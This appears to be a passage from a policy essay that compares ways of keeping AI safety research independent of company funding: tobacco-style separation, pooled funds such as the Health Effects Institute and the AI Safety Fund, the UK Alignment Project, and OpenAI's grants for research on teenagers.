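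None of this would correct a comparison that was unfair from the start, such as a registered test that runs a competitor's model with settings that hurt its performance.

### Separation

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that came into force in 2005, contains the strongest formal separation between an industry and public health. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's commercial interests. In 2008 the treaty's members agreed on guidelines based on the principle that the industry's interests and public health are in "irreconcilable conflict". The guidelines advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it and to refuse partnerships with them.

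Article 5.3 covers policymaking, so it does not forbid a university from accepting a tobacco industry grant. Universities and journals have made their own rules. *PLoS Medicine* stopped considering tobacco-funded papers in 2010, and the *BMJ* followed in 2013. In 2003, the *BMJ* published a study, partly funded by the tobacco industry, that found no significant link between passive smoking and deaths. Its editor defended the decision because he thought refusing research over its funding would be a form of censorship. His successors decided that the industry had for too long used the reputation of journals to mislead people.

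There is little evidence on whether the bans made the literature more accurate. Companies can also get around them by paying through another body. Researchers examined nine papers with authors funded by the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and only one explicitly named Philip Morris as the ultimate source of the money, according to Times Higher Education's *Force researchers to declare tobacco funding, scholars say*. An editor cannot enforce a ban without knowing where the money came from, so bans depend on disclosure too.

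Universities have been less willing to cut ties with other industries than with tobacco. *Academic collaborations and public health* (Urai, 2026) compares the tobacco and fossil fuel industries in the Netherlands. Many academics accept that the conflict with tobacco companies is irreconcilable, but many universities justify working with oil and gas companies if the research is linked to the energy transition. Urai argues that both industries have cast doubt on health risks and shifted blame to consumers. AI companies would find it even easier to argue for an exception, since safety research is by definition meant to make their products less dangerous.

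Separation would also hinder research more in AI than it did in tobacco. Epidemiologists who refused cigarette money could still study smokers. If an AI journal refused papers from anyone with company money, METR could still publish there, because it accepts none. If the journal also counted free tokens and special access, it would have to refuse the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which outsiders could do only with OpenAI's cooperation. The companies would continue their own research and publish it without the journal.

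For separation to work, independent researchers would need a legal right of access. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives them one for social media by requiring the largest platforms to provide data to regulator-approved researchers studying serious risks to the public. Applicants must disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests. A similar law for AI would let researchers refuse company money and still study AI, but someone would have to pay for the computing power and protect the companies' secrets.

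A narrower version, closer to what Article 5.3 requires, would keep company staff out of official bodies that judge AI risks. Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind could not have served on the UN panel, though the panel could still have questioned her as a witness. The panel would have lost some expertise, but much less than the field would lose under a ban on company-supported research.

### Pooled money under independent control

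The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980, studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pays roughly half of its core budget, and vehicle and engine makers pay the rest. The sponsors can suggest subjects, but a committee of outside scientists chooses the studies. A second committee, which played no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results, and the institute publishes them with its comments whether or not they suit the sponsors.

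The institute's best-known work began with a dispute over confidential data. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. When the EPA cited this study and a larger one to justify new limits on fine particles, industry groups demanded the underlying data. The Harvard team had promised its subjects confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent check. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa got access to the records and in 2000 largely confirmed the findings of both studies.

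Vehicle makers had therefore helped pay for a result that supported stricter pollution rules. The institute has also published results that vehicle makers welcomed, such as a 2015 finding that exhaust from new diesel engines did not cause lung cancer in rats. Two examples cannot establish that its research is unbiased, but its structure gives neither sponsor an easy way to suppress unfavorable findings. The sponsors also have different interests, since the EPA regulates the companies.

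The closest equivalent that AI companies have set up themselves is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable donors, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, initially ran the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own Forum took over.

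| | Health Effects Institute | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The US government and vehicle makers, about half each | Four AI companies and charitable donors |
| Who chooses projects | A committee of outside scientists | Meridian ran the selection at first; the Forum has managed the fund since 2025 |
| Who may veto publication | Neither sponsor | The fund's calls for proposals favour open publication and mention no veto for funders |
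| Is payment guaranteed? | No, but both sponsors have renewed it for decades | No; the Forum is spending what remains of the original money |

The change of manager matters most for the choice of projects. Meridian managed the fund in 2024 and told applicants in AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biological risks, that the fund was independent of its funders and that critics of those funders could win grants. In December 2025 the Forum announced that it had chosen 11 projects from over 100 proposals and awarded them more than $5 million in total. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. They may have been entirely independent, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing who they were.

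The winners included capable and sometimes critical groups. Three of them, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, later assessed models or safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which had contributed to the fund. This could be because few organisations can do such work. But a pooled fund does not make a group independent of a company if the group needs that company's permission for its next project.

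The fund's rules also limited what researchers could study. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* restricted first-round grants to research on deployed versions of the most advanced models. A call for cybersecurity projects, AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), required them to focus on such models "and their deployed versions". Researchers could get money to study a chatbot on sale but would have struggled to get it for models that a company used only internally, like some of those that caused the incidents of 2026. The companies may have had good security reasons for the limit, but it left them in sole control of an important subject.

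The two funds look more alike in their publication rules. Meridian promised to make the first round's results public, and in later calls it scored applicants on how openly they would share their work. Applicants could ask to restrict findings that might help someone cause harm. Research on biological weapons needs this exception, but a fund that uses it should have someone other than the companies decide when it applies.

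The funding is the least secure part. Vehicle makers had a continuing reason to support the Health Effects Institute, because American law required them to show that their emission controls did not create new health risks. The Forum plans to spend the remainder of its fund on "narrowly-scoped research projects". A researcher who wants to follow chatbot users for five years cannot rely on a fund that supports one-year projects and may soon run out. An annual levy based on company revenue would be more secure, and a company could not reduce it after an unwelcome result.

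The British government's AI Security Institute started a fund in 2025, the Alignment Project, that is closer to the Health Effects Institute in some ways. Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the total at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and says the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI's share is about a fifth, so the project would survive if OpenAI left. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that its money does not influence how the project selects research. The subjects include game theory and computational complexity, which helps fill the gap in theory that ARM Fund complained about.

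The project is still not fully independent. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic and Amazon among the project's other backers and says Zico Kolter is on its expert advisory board. Kolter, a computer scientist, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. The government's interests may also be closer to the companies' than the EPA's were to those of vehicle makers. When it announced the grants, the department said that progress on alignment would increase trust in AI and support its adoption. A government that wants people to use AI has good reason to fund research on making it safe, but less reason to fund research that might persuade them to avoid it.

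### OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers

A company can also promise independence while running the whole programme itself. On 8 September, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with individual grants of up to $1 million. Most of the topics belong to AI ethics research as defined here, so the programme is evidence about the terms a company offers, not about the quality of AI safety research.

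One of OpenAI's criteria was independence, meaning whether a project could produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI providers. Applicants had to disclose their financial ties and explain how they would protect the teenagers in their studies. OpenAI also said it might prefer research involving ChatGPT. Unlike Coca-Cola's exercise research, such studies would draw attention to the sponsor's product.

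But OpenAI also decides which researchers meet the independence criterion. A panel of "internal experts and advisors" reviews the applications, and one criterion is how well a project complements the company's internal research agenda. Read generously, this means OpenAI wants outsiders to study what its staff have overlooked, but it could also lead to industrial selection.

OpenAI is likely to have many applicants. An earlier programme, announced in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), offered up to $2 million and attracted more than 1,000 applications. At $50,000 per grant, it could have funded at most 40 of those applications, or less than 4%. With so many rejected, even a slight preference for researchers who blame teenagers' circumstances more than a chatbot's design could change which research gets done. Publishing the reviewers' names and a summary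 of the rejected proposals would let outsiders look for such a preference.

The rules on publication are weak. Every team must send OpenAI a final report, and an interim update in early 2027 that may include early findings. OpenAI "strongly" encourages teams to publish but does not require it. If a team found that ChatGPT made some teenagers lonelier, but lost interest or was afraid to publish, OpenAI could be the only one outside the team to know. OpenAI did not claim a veto over publication in the announcement, but winners must accept a grant agreement, and OpenAI did not say whether the agreement would protect their right to publish.

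SmarterArticles (2026), in the critical blog post *The Experiment Already Running*, adds that OpenAI did not require researchers to register their plans in advance. The blogger also thinks the deadline for the interim update favours quick surveys over long studies, since OpenAI was to notify winners by 13 November and their ethics reviews could take months. A long study remains possible because OpenAI asked only for an update by that deadline, but a team hoping for another grant might prefer to have something to report.

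The timing was also awkward, because OpenAI invited applications three weeks after launching ChatGPT for Teens. According to TGCOM24's *OpenAI lancia una versione di ChatGPT per teenager*, that version became the default for users who had registered an age between 13 and 17. The parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself were already suing the company. Researchers could still produce findings that improve the product, but they could not measure how those teenagers were doing before the launch unless someone had already collected the data.

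OpenAI accepted stronger terms two months later. In *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, published on 12 November, it pledged $2 million to an international research network and signed a charter on AI for children. OpenAI says that under the charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions and the findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. The money is for shared tools to measure the effects of AI on children, which may threaten a company less than a study of its own chatbot. But OpenAI could write the same two promises into the grant agreements for its research on teenagers.
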